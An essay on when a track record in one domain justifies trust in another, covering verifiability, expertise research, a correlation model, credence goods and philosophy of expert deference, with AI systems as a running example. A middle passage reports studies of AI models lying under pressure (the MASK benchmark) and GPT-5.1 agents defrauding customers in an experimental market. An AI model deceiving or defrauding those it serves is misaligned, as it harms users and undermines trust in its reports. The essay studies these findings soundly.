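# When a good track record in one domain earns unearned deference in another

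## What a track record shows, and where answers cannot be checked

A track record is a set of past answers or actions that someone has checked against outcomes. A weather forecaster adds to one daily, because each forecast can be compared with the next day's weather. A chess player's rating summarizes one as a number. People rely on track records to decide whom to believe about questions they cannot settle themselves, and this usually serves them well. The habit is harder to defend when the record comes from one kind of question and the advice concerns another. When a surgeon with excellent results gives a view on schools, or an AI system that has proved difficult theorems gives a view on foreign policy, listeners give the new opinion some of the credit earned by the operations or proofs. Experiments can measure how much credit they give, while how much they should give is a question for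 probability theory and philosophy.

A domain is a set of questions that require roughly the same knowledge and that people judge by the same standard. The boundaries are approximate. Chess openings and endings are one domain for most purposes, though a coach might separate them. Deference means adopting another's answer because it is theirs, without being able to confirm it. Carry-over of trust occurs when performance on one task changes how much people trust the performer on a different task.

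The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) describes a novice who has to defer to experts. The novice has no opinions in the domain, or too little confidence in them to judge experts by them, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to decide. Socrates considers an early version of this problem in Plato's *Charmides*, when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs or fewer false ones in the domain than the vast majority of people, also meets some minimum standard, and can use this knowledge to answer new questions in the domain. Someone can have a reputation for expertise without having this knowledge.

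A commentator's prominence in newspapers or on television may not reflect accuracy. Writing for Project Syndicate, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described a hopeful view, in which competition for airtime weeds out pundits with bad records, and a sceptical one, in which the media cater to popular prejudice and fame may even go with lower accuracy. The only way to decide between these views is to write the forecasts down and score them, because airtime is not itself a track record.

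Where a real record exists, the case for deferring is strong. The philosopher Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out the track-record argument: if a source reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to be right if you adopt its answer, and mixing in your own reasons risks making you less accurate. Suppose a program answers nine in ten yes-or-no questions correctly, its user answers six in ten correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 42 questions in every hundred, and the program will be right on 36 of those, or six times in seven. Lange himself would have users weigh a reliable system's output alongside their own reasons, not replace those reasons with it. Either way, the calculation depends on the nine-in-ten figure, which someone must have measured on questions like the one at hand.

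### Domains ordered by feedback

In some domains, people can check an answer immediately. When a chess game ends, both players know the result. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) gives examples from the work people now hand to language models: a programmer can run code against automatic tests, a mathematician can check a formal proof with a program called Lean, and anyone can click on a web address to see whether it is real.

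Checking a prediction about next year's election takes almost no effort, but someone has to wait for the election and must have written the prediction down clearly enough to score. Other answers are both slow and expensive to check. To check a predicted protein structure, a biologist has to determine the real one in the laboratory. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test on a general population.

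In the most extreme cases, the person deciding will never learn whether they were right. People who act on a prediction about the next century will die before it can be checked. One-off strategic choices do have outcomes, but those outcomes don't show whether another choice would have been better. For example, a general who attacks and wins does not learn whether waiting would have won with fewer losses. Waiting would not settle many moral questions, because people disagree about what would count as getting the answer right.

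Sorting cases into easy and hard hides how these obstacles differ in kind. The forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares it to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader replied that tasks which are merely expensive to verify deserve their own class, because AI will probably take them over much sooner than the rest. The distinction also matters for trust, because a larger budget can make an expensive question checkable but does not help settle a dispute about values.

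Whether an answer can be checked also depends on who is checking. Wei points out that anyone with the answer key can check a competition mathematics problem at a glance, while someone without it may have to solve the problem. Without the key, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A pathologist may be able to confirm a diagnosis in an hour, while the patient can only accept or refuse it. A domain is therefore uncheckable when the person deciding whom to believe cannot compare the answer with an outcome or a proof, even if someone else could. The number of people able to check can also shrink. An article from MIT Sloan notes that people learn to verify AI output through experience, and that AI is taking over the entry-level work where they used to gain it. The economist Christian Catalini calls this the "missing junior loop".

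Someone who cannot check an answer may still be able to check its source. Goldman's example is a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. A track record is indirect evidence of this kind, and it supports trusting a source on a new question only to the extent that the question resembles those the source was tested on.

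### When experience produces skill

When people have no track record to check, they usually rely on experience instead. An adviser who has done the job for thirty years seems to have been tested throughout that time. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when that impression is right. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The first is a regular environment, in which cues that a person could observe have stable relationships with the events that follow. The second is an adequate chance to learn those relationships through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback.

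The reasoning starts from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition: a cue in the situation calls up a memory, which supplies the answer. Without valid cues, there is nothing to recognise, and without feedback on which hunches were right, people learn wrong associations as readily as right ones. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit have both valid cues and feedback. Some of them could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. When researchers took them through particular cases, the nurses described a range of cues, some of them absent from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. A trader picking a single stock is in a much worse position, because any public information that predicted the price would already have moved it.

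A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because a skilled player reliably finds the better bet, even though they will still lose many hands.

Feedback can also mislead. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who calls a domain "kind" when feedback is accurate and reliable, as it is for a meteorologist, and "wicked" when it is absent or biased. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested each intuition by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true, and his record looked superb, because he was spreading the disease.

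More often, people never get feedback, or they get it and it changes nothing. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure of them. He named this the illusion of validity. He and Klein conclude that confidence tends to depend on how consistent the available information is, so weak, redundant evidence can make a person very sure.

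This is why a long career does not always amount to a track record. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on some of their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term failures is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". After thirty years, they may have thousands of checked answers about the next month and almost none about the next decade. Some people will still have impressive records by chance. If 1,024 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all ten right, and that person is the most likely to attract public attention. Kahneman and Klein say the financial industry offers many examples of people whose luck has convinced them that they are skilled.

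They judge long-range political forecasting most harshly. They cite Tetlock's long study of expert predictions, in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, since the failure of every group in a study cannot prove that no one could ever succeed. But the specialists had no record of beating an ordinary reader, which is most of what a person needs to know when choosing whom to believe.

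People in a single profession are often good at some tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise in groups including livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Their finance example is the closest to the problem of misplaced trust. An analyst may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced, though the two sound like the same subject to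 a client.

Some professionals know where their competence stops. Klein found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their field. He and Kahneman connect this reluctance with the standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error in those fields. The people most willing to judge matters outside their field may therefore be those whose judgments have been least corrected by outcomes.

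*Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, reports a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but emerges only under specifiable conditions. These conditions apply to intuitive judgment, however. An adviser with no track record may still offer an argument that the listener can check step by step, and accepting a conclusion on those grounds is not deference.

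### What makes deference unearned

Suppose an interviewer shows a world chess champion an endgame, and the champion says White wins. The interviewer then asks about a war, and the champion says the retreating side should refuse a ceasefire because its position will improve by spring. She gives both answers quickly and in the same assured tone.

The champion's first answer draws on thousands of games in a regular environment with immediate feedback, and anyone who doubts it can play the position out against a strong computer. Her second answer has no such backing. Kahneman and Klein list warfare, along with poker, as an uncertain environment in which better moves reliably improve the odds, so an officer with long experience of combat may have intuitions worth hearing, but the champion has no such experience. And as far as her advice depends on the politics of the next several years, it is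 the kind of long-range forecast that even the specialists did badly at.

Deference is unearned when it exceeds what the evidence about the source supports, whether or not the advice turns out to be right. If a chess champion correctly predicts that a retreating army will recover by spring, a listener who took her word for it still had no better grounds than for believing a lucky guess. If she misjudges an endgame, those who believed her were wrong, but they had excellent evidence for deferring to her. The distinction matters most where answers can't be checked, because the evidence about the source is then the only basis for judging whether the trust was misplaced.

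Whether deference is unearned also depends on how much is given. The champion is presumably intelligent and used to thinking several moves ahead, which may be worth something on the subject of war. A listener can reasonably give her view as much weight as any thoughtful newspaper reader's, but not as much as a general's. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for the tendency of one good impression to raise judgments of unrelated qualities. People can also make the opposite error and ignore a source whose record does bear on the question.

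### One system for every question

Everyone can see when a chess champion who talks about war has changed the subject, but the change is much harder to notice with a general-purpose AI system. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) begins with a student who has an AI correct the grammar of an essay and then, without hesitation, trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city. Both answers come through the same interface, often in the same conversation, and nothing marks the point where the student moves beyond the tasks on which the system has proved itself. Lange argues that AI systems also lack the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that show people when a human expert is out of their depth. That is too strong for present chatbots, which often hedge, but hedging helps only if it is more frequent where the system is weaker.

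There is reason to expect the skill behind those answers to be greater on tasks where answers can be checked. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explains in *Verifiability* (2025) that a neural network can be trained to work extremely well on a task it can practise, meaning one where it can start afresh, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Mathematics and programming allow this kind of practice, but strategic work and tasks that mix real-world knowledge with context and common sense mostly do not, so developers have to rely on imitation or hope that ability generalises. Wei expects the same unevenness because of his "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

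Karpathy and Wei argue from how training works and do not measure the gap. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

This creates a sampling problem for anyone deciding how far to trust such a system. People can confirm its successes only on checkable tasks, which are also the tasks on which training works best. A record of those successes will therefore tend to overstate how well the system does on questions whose answers nobody can check. Users do not seem to correct for this unprompted. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, when people moved to a new task with the same simulated assistant, their expectations depended on what they had come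 to believe during the previous task.

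## How much success in one domain should count in another

People can reasonably judge an assistant on a new task by how it did on the last one if ability at the two tasks tends to go together, because success at one is then evidence about the other. A simple statistical model shows how strong that evidence is and what its strength depends on.

### A model with two domains

Suppose everyone in some population has a level of skill θA in domain A, where people can check answers, and a level θB in domain B, where they can't. In A the average skill is μA and the standard deviation, which measures how widely people differ, is σA. The corresponding figures for B are μB and σB. The correlation ρ measures how closely the two skills go together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If both skills follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, someone with skill θA has an expected skill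 in B of

μB + ρ(σB/σA)(θA − μA)

and their actual skill in B varies around that figure with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of

σB²(1 − ρ²).

The adviser's estimated ability in B is the average person's ability in B plus a fraction ρ of the adviser's lead over the average in A, converted into B's units.

Let both averages be 60 and both standard deviations 10, and consider an adviser whose skill in A is 90. Only about one person in 740 is that good. What a listener should expect in B depends heavily on ρ:

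| Correlation ρ | Expected skill in B | Remaining standard deviation | Chance that skill in B exceeds 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84 | 6 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 66 | 9.8 | 8% |
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 2% |

With a correlation of 0.2, the adviser's success in A still means they are more than three times as likely as a random person to have a skill above 80 in B. But a listener who assumes their skill in B is 90 is probably overrating them by a wide margin, and would do better to find someone with even a moderately good record in B.

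High skill in A raises expected skill in B only slightly when people differ little in their skill in B. That seems to be the case in long-range political forecasting, where Tetlock's specialists did no better than newspaper readers. If σB, the spread of skill in B, were 1 instead of 10, an adviser with a skill of 90 in A would have an expected skill of only 62.4 in B, even with a correlation of 0.8.

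### Why a longer record in A does not settle B

In practice nobody observes skill directly. They see a record of n trials, and luck moves the result of each trial away from the adviser's true skill, with a standard deviation of s. A listener can allow for this by multiplying the adviser's lead in A by

σA²/(σA² + s²/n)

before putting it into the formula. If s is 20, four trials with an average of 90 give a factor of one half. The best estimate of the adviser's skill in A is then 75, and with a correlation of 0.8 the estimate for B is 72. A hundred trials with the same average raise the factor to 0.96 and the estimate for B to 83.

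As trials in A accumulate, the uncertainty about A disappears, but the variance for B never falls below σB²(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.2, four trials in A leave a standard deviation of 9.9 in B, and a million trials leave 9.8. A single, equally noisy trial in B would lower it to 8.9. An unlimited record in A reduces the uncertainty about B as much as about seven trials in B would if the correlation is 0.8, and as much as one sixth of a trial would if it is 0.2. When an AI system adds another thousand proofs to its record, observers learn a little more about its mathematics but almost nothing more about its judgment of foreign policy.

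### Why the correlation is hard to find out

To estimate a correlation, a researcher needs scores in both domains for many people or systems, and B has no scores where it has no outcomes. Researchers can ask other people to rate the advisers' views on B instead, but raters who know about an adviser's success in A may give higher ratings because of it, and this halo effect would look like a real correlation between the skills. Researchers can also use checkable questions that resemble B, but then they need to know how closely the questions resemble it.

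If a listener does not know the correlation between the two skills, an impressive record in A can leave them less certain about the adviser's skill in B. Suppose they think correlations of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely. Their expected value for the adviser's skill in B is 75, halfway between 66 and 84, but the standard deviation is about 12, compared with 10 for a complete stranger. The adviser's 30-point lead in A matters much more if the skills are closely related, and the listener doesn't know whether they are.

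Overestimating an AI may also do more harm than underestimating it. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI system. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a larger AI makes their joint performance worse. A worker who underrates it still benefits from a larger AI, but more slowly. The result is theoretical and assumes that the worker's own effort still adds something.

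Even a well-measured correlation between skills may not hold for a new kind of agent outside the population studied. Among people, skills may be correlated because the same schooling, motivation and general ability help with many tasks. A chess engine plays better than any person without having any of these. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe a model, similar to those behind standardised tests, in which each agent has a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty. In this model, an agent that is better than another at one task is better at all of them. They note that whether AI systems have any such consistent ranking is still an open question.

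They also found that ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of their 414 school mathematics questions correctly, against 67% for the average person, but, unlike a person, it was no more likely to succeed on the questions that people found easy. That model is now very old, and its scores are weak evidence about current systems. The finding still shows why a correlation measured in people should be measured again in machines.

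### What selection and training do to the correlation

Selecting people for their skill in A lowers the correlation between A and B among those selected. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 in the whole population, and a club admits only people whose skill in A is above 80. The correlation inside the club is only about 0.4, because members differ little in A and most of the differences between them in B have other causes. If the correlation in the whole population is 0.2, it falls to 0.07 inside the club.

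The formula still holds for a member of the club. Someone with a skill of 90 in A has an expected skill of 84 in B, as long as the listener uses the whole population's figures throughout. But the members' ranking in A is a poor guide to which of them to consult about B. A researcher who combined the correlation inside the club with the standard deviations of the whole population would underestimate how well skill in A predicts skill in B.

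Public attention selects people in another way, because someone can become known for either skill. Imagine 100 people, of whom ten are excellent at A and ten at B, with no relationship between the two. On average, one person is excellent at both, so 19 people are excellent at A, B or both. If the public hears only of those 19, one of the ten who are excellent at A is also excellent at B, while the nine who are not excellent at A are all excellent at B. Among well-known people, excellence in A is therefore evidence against excellence in B, because it already explains why someone is well known.

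Training a system on A creates a more serious problem. Suppose the correlation of 0.8 exists because a general ability raises both skills, while other abilities help with only one. A developer gives an AI system intensive practice that raises its skill in A from 65 to 90 and leaves its skill in B unchanged. Its expected skill in B is still 64, but an observer who applied the old correlation to its score of 90 would expect 84. If developers give different systems very different amounts of this practice, the correlation itself also falls. It drops from 0.8 to about 0.4 when the gains from practice have a standard deviation of 17 points and are unrelated to general ability.

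Karpathy's argument about automatic rewards suggests that this kind of practice is easiest to provide in domains where answers can be checked, so the old correlation is most likely to mislead there. But practice on A may also improve general ability, in which case some of the gain will carry over to B. How much depends on the system and how its developers trained it, so it cannot be worked out from the model.

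### Knowing the answer and giving it

An adviser can know the right answer and give a different one, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. A track record in a domain where answers can be checked reflects both competence and honesty, but the honesty was shown when a lie might have been caught, and the adviser's incentives are different when nobody will ever find out.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure accuracy and honesty separately in AI models. They gave a model a task that pressured it to state something false, then asked it about the same point several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They counted the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief, whether or not the belief was true. None of the leading models in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46%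 of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of that negative correlation may come from the scoring. A model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot count as lying about it, so ignorance can look like honesty. But the results don't show that honesty improves with accuracy. The models tested date from early 2025 or before. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that accidental false statements have since become less common in frontier models, while researchers have documented distinct incidents of strategic dishonesty.

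Economists have long studied markets where the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer doesn't. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, classify goods by what buyers can find out. Everyone knows what petrol is like, a shopper can inspect clothes before buying them, and a drinker learns the quality of a wine by drinking it. The buyer of a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973, may not learn even afterwards whether they got what they needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city as examples. A mechanic can do too little work, do too much, or charge for work he never did. Drivers sometimes ask for the old part back, which proves that the mechanic replaced it, but only a driver who can recognise a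 defect will know whether it needed replacing.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) describes in detail the standard experimental market, in which four experts compete for four customers and every expert diagnoses every problem correctly. Half of the problems are big and half are small. Solving a problem is worth 10 to the customer. A big problem needs a treatment that costs the expert 6, while a small one needs only a treatment that costs 2. An unconstrained, selfish expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Customers who foresee this will pay no more than 3, and the whole market produces gains of 12, half the 24 that honest treatment would produce, even though every diagnosis is correct.

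Human experts usually behave better than this, because many of them care about their customers. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews an experiment in which fewer than a quarter of the sellers behaved as the standard assumption of selfishness predicts. But fraud is still common. A patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 50 of them recommended treatment.

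Balafoutas and Kerschbamer find no systematic effect of reputation on fraud, although one might expect experts who want repeat business to be more honest. In a field experiment they describe, an undercover customer claimed at some garages to be new in town and looking for a reliable mechanic, and at others to be about to leave town. The prospect of repeat business had no detectable effect on unnecessary or inadequate repairs, though it lowered the average diagnosis fee by about 37%. The mechanics may have competed on the fee because customers could see it. If so, a good reputation may mostly reflect the parts of a service that customers can judge.

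Erlei and Meub ran the same kind of market with agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both experts and customers. The experts kept defrauding customers over 16 rounds unless the researchers told them to care about others, and letting customers recognise individual experts had small and inconsistent effects. Experts told to value the total gains of both sides rarely committed fraud. The model and its perfect diagnoses were the same in both cases, so customers could not infer its honesty from its competence. The agents played an abstract game with explicit payoffs, and a commercial assistant may behave differently.

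In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, an earlier study with human customers, Erlei (2025) let human experts delegate their decisions to an AI and choose its objective. When customers could see these objectives, they favoured experts who had told the AI to consider customers' interests, and the market became much more efficient. These gains disappeared when the objectives were hidden.

### Staking a reputation on a second product

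An adviser's success in one domain can still be a reason to trust their honesty in another if lying in the second would lose them their reputation in the first. Economists have made this argument about umbrella branding, which means selling several products under one name. Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, argues that a firm that puts an established name on a new product is in effect posting a bond. If customers think the firm has misled them, they may conclude that both products are bad and stop buying the old one too.

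In Hakenes and Peitz's (2004) model in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, customers will pay v for a good product in each of two periods, and making it good costs the firm c in total. A bad product costs nothing to make, but customers discover the fault after the first period with probability δ and stop buying. A firm with one product earns 2v − c if it is honest and expects v + (1 − δ)v if it cheats, so honesty pays if c is no more than δv.

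Now suppose the firm sells two such products under one name, and customers who find a fault in either stop buying both. A firm that cheats on both keeps its second-period sales only if customers miss both faults, which happens with probability (1 − δ)². Honesty then pays if c is at most δ(2 − δ)v. If v is 10 and δ is 0.4, this limit rises from 4 to 6.4, so a firm whose cost of quality is 5 would cheat under two names but not under one.

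When a firm sells two products under one name, customers can rationally carry trust from one to the other, even if the two require unrelated skills, because they are ready to punish the firm on both products if one disappoints. Thal (2007), in *On the Signaling and Feedback Effects of Umbrella Branding*, shows that a shared name can also indicate similar quality when firms cannot choose how good their products are. A firm with one good product and one bad one may prefer separate names, because the bad product would endanger the good one's reputation. The published version of that work, *Linking reputations through umbrella branding* (Miklós-Thal, 2012), concludes that a shared name can signal that two products are alike in quality, but not that their quality is high, so customers still need to know how good one of them is.

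The argument depends on customers having some chance of discovering faults in the second product. Hakenes and Peitz show that when the products differ, the firm will make the second one well only if the probability that customers detect its faults, δ2, is at least c2/(v1 + v2), where c2 is the cost of making it well and v1 and v2 are what customers will pay for each good product. If v2 is 10 and c2 is 5, a firm that sells only the second product needs a δ2 of at least 0.5. If it also sells a first product with a v1 of 90, whose faults customers usually notice, a δ2 of 0.05 can be enough. A valuable reputation can thus make up for a low chance of detection, but not for a δ2 of zero, because the firm then risks nothing by cheating on the second product.

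A company that sells one AI assistant for every purpose is in a similar position. A customer who discovers that its tax advice was wrong may also stop paying for its help with programming, so the company has a commercial reason to get tax advice right, even if customers rarely discover mistakes. It has no such reason to care about the accuracy of a prediction that nobody alive will see tested. Even where customers do find mistakes, a company that wants to keep them may still not know how to improve the assistant's advice.

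Competition can also weaken the bond. In Rasmusen's *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (2016), competition lowers the price of the first product until the profit is just enough to keep the firm honest about that product. The firm then has no extra profit to stake on a second product, so only a firm with a monopoly on at least one product can extend its reputation. By this reasoning, an AI developer with several close rivals has less to stake than one with a large lead.

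Economists disagree about how often shared names work as signals. Wernerfelt's original result assumed that extending a brand costs more than creating a new one, and in *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 2012) he admitted that he had never liked this assumption. He was responding to Sridhar Moorthy, who had assumed the opposite and found that brand extensions signal quality only in narrow circumstances, and he argued that extensions have hidden costs, including the risk to the old product. Hakenes and Peitz's model also has an outcome in which customers expect bad products and the firm supplies them, so a shared name makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it.

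Some evidence suggests that customers do punish the whole brand when one product fails. Rasmusen cites a study of supermarket purchases in which a food company launched a new product under the name of a successful one. The new product failed, and people who already bought the original then bought less of it. However, these customers could judge the new product by eating it, while someone taking advice in an uncheckable domain has no similar way to judge the advice.

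## What philosophers say about experts who speak outside their field

Philosophers usually approach misplaced deference through the case of a layperson who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to decide. She can try to settle the issue herself, which is unlikely to work when the experts have spent years on it, or she can try to assess each expert's reliability. Goldman and his successors recommend the second. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and licences), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

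### Choosing between two experts

An expert's arguments are of limited help to a layperson, who often cannot tell whether the premises are true. She can still watch how experts debate each other. If one rebuts every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman accepts this as evidence but warns that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching. A practised speaker can also be as fluent on a subject she knows nothing about as on her own.

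The agreement of other experts adds evidence only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Learning that she believes it turns even odds into odds of four to one, and the agreement of an equally good colleague who works separately raises them to sixteen to one. The agreement of a disciple who believes whatever she believes leaves them at four to one. Goldman shows that the same holds for a disciple who agrees with her 80% of the time, if he is equally likely to agree when she is right and when she is wrong.

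In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle behind it is not true in general. The principle can fail, for example, when the layperson doesn't know how good the leading expert is. If the expert's disciple is a good judge of whom to follow, his choice to follow her is some evidence of how good she is.

Information about an expert's interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of that gap could be because companies sponsor research on drugs they expect to do well, but a layperson would still be wise to ask who paid for the research.

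Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence laypeople have of expertise, but someone who cannot judge answers in a field seems unable to judge past answers either. He responds that laypeople can sometimes check an answer later, even if they couldn't when it was given. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. If someone's answers repeatedly turn out to be right when checked later, laypeople can infer that the person has some special knowledge without acquiring it themselves. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands.

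Track records also give the other kinds of evidence much of their value. Experts with good records train students, award qualifications and assess their colleagues, so a degree or a consensus means more to an outsider if it traces back to people whose answers someone has checked. A juror who cannot investigate a witness's record during a trial can at least ask about qualifications. But a good record supports these judgments only within its own field. Astronomers who predict eclipses can vouch for other astronomers, but their success is not evidence for anyone's views on monetary policy.

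*No Trespassing!* is more pessimistic about laypeople, and argues that they would need expertise to use such criteria well enough to escape scepticism. Some general knowledge does seem to matter. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, describe a survey in which many people distrusted scientists on vaccines, climate change, genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. Distrust was most common among people who knew little about how the scientific method limits what scientists can claim. This association doesn't show that teaching people about the method would make them more trusting.

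### Questions with no independent check

Some fields may have no track records that a layperson could ever check. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if an average adult can recognise its successes, and subtle if only experts can. Most people cannot follow a calculation in aeronautical engineering, but they can see that planes rarely crash. Particle physics has no such visible successes of its own, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work, so outsiders have an indirect reason to trust the physicists. A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such connection to an obvious one. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics, and that philosophy may be another.

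A field can become less subtle when outsiders gain a way to check its work. Nguyen counts number theory as subtle because he cannot distinguish a good proof from machine-generated garbage. Outsiders can now check a formal proof with programs such as Lean, although they still have to trust someone to tell them what the formal statement means.

Physics and engineering also show how trust can properly pass from one field to another. Reactors would fail if the relevant physics were badly wrong, so a working reactor partly tests the physics. A chess champion's victories do not test her views on war, because she would have won the same games whatever those views were.

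The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that there is no good independent check on moral expertise. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, and an optician can test a person's sight, but in morality, as Nguyen quotes her, "we possess no analogue to an eye exam". If people's friendships and marriages improve after they take someone's moral advice, that seems to count in the adviser's favour, but people who disagree about morality may also disagree about which changes are improvements, and the right advice sometimes makes a person's life harder.

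McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) raises a problem for moral realists, who think that moral questions have correct answers independent of anyone's opinion. If they are right, it is puzzling that deferring to a moral expert seems so much more suspicious than deferring to a chemist. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion by comparing moral deference to deferring to a peer, someone no better placed than oneself to know the answer.

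Michael Cholbi, another philosopher, reached the bleaker conclusion that nobody can make use of moral expertise. As Nguyen reconstructs his argument, non-experts cannot recognise a moral expert, and experts do not need one. Nguyen replies that most people fall between non-expert and expert. Someone whose friend reaches the same moral conclusions as she does, but in minutes instead of weeks, may defer to him when she has to decide quickly. A student whose academic adviser keeps producing arguments that change his mind has reason to think she is better at moral reasoning than he is.

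In one of Nguyen's cases, a man who knows he is insensitive about race asks a friend whether his Halloween costume is offensive. He cannot judge the friend's views on race directly, but his trust carries over from other moral questions on which the friend's judgment has been good. Nguyen accepts this reasoning on the assumption that the different parts of morality are not isolated from one another, so good judgment in one correlates with good judgment in others. The man has no independent way to test that assumption.

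All of these methods rely on a person's own moral judgment, so they cannot settle disputes between people whose judgments differ. Those people may even disagree about what makes someone an expert, since Cholbi argues in a book chapter that the conditions for moral expertise depend on moral theory. The methods also fail people whose judgment is bad. A committed racist who chooses advisers this way will choose other racists, and their agreement will make him more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen to someone who is neither lazy nor malicious. Listening to everyone equally would not solve the problem, because in computer models by Bert Baumgaertner, which Nguyen cites, it worked only if people's confidence was correlated with their accuracy.

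### Epistemic trespassing

Without a track record in the relevant field to go on, a layperson may be tempted to rely on one from another field. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) examines the experts who invite this mistake, called epistemic trespassers. They are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack competence. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and says that experts in it need enough evidence to answer those questions reliably or responsibly and enough skill to interpret the evidence well.

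The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his activism against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. After medical researchers tested the doses and concluded that they did not have these benefits, the medical establishment dismissed him as a crackpot, and he accused it of fraud and careless science. Vitamin manufacturers funded his campaign and made fortunes. Ballantyne points out that trespassers can mislead people who trust them and take up the time of real experts, who have to refute them. Studies were at least able to check Pauling's claims, which would not have been possible if he had made a similar mistake on a cognitive island.

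Ballantyne finds an ancient version of the problem in Plato's *Apology*, where Socrates meets Athenians whose success in their own crafts has convinced them that they are wise about the most important matters too.

He thinks trespassing is common today because many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. He calls these hybridized questions. One of his examples is the question of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A specialist in any one of these fields who answers confidently on her own may be trespassing without noticing.

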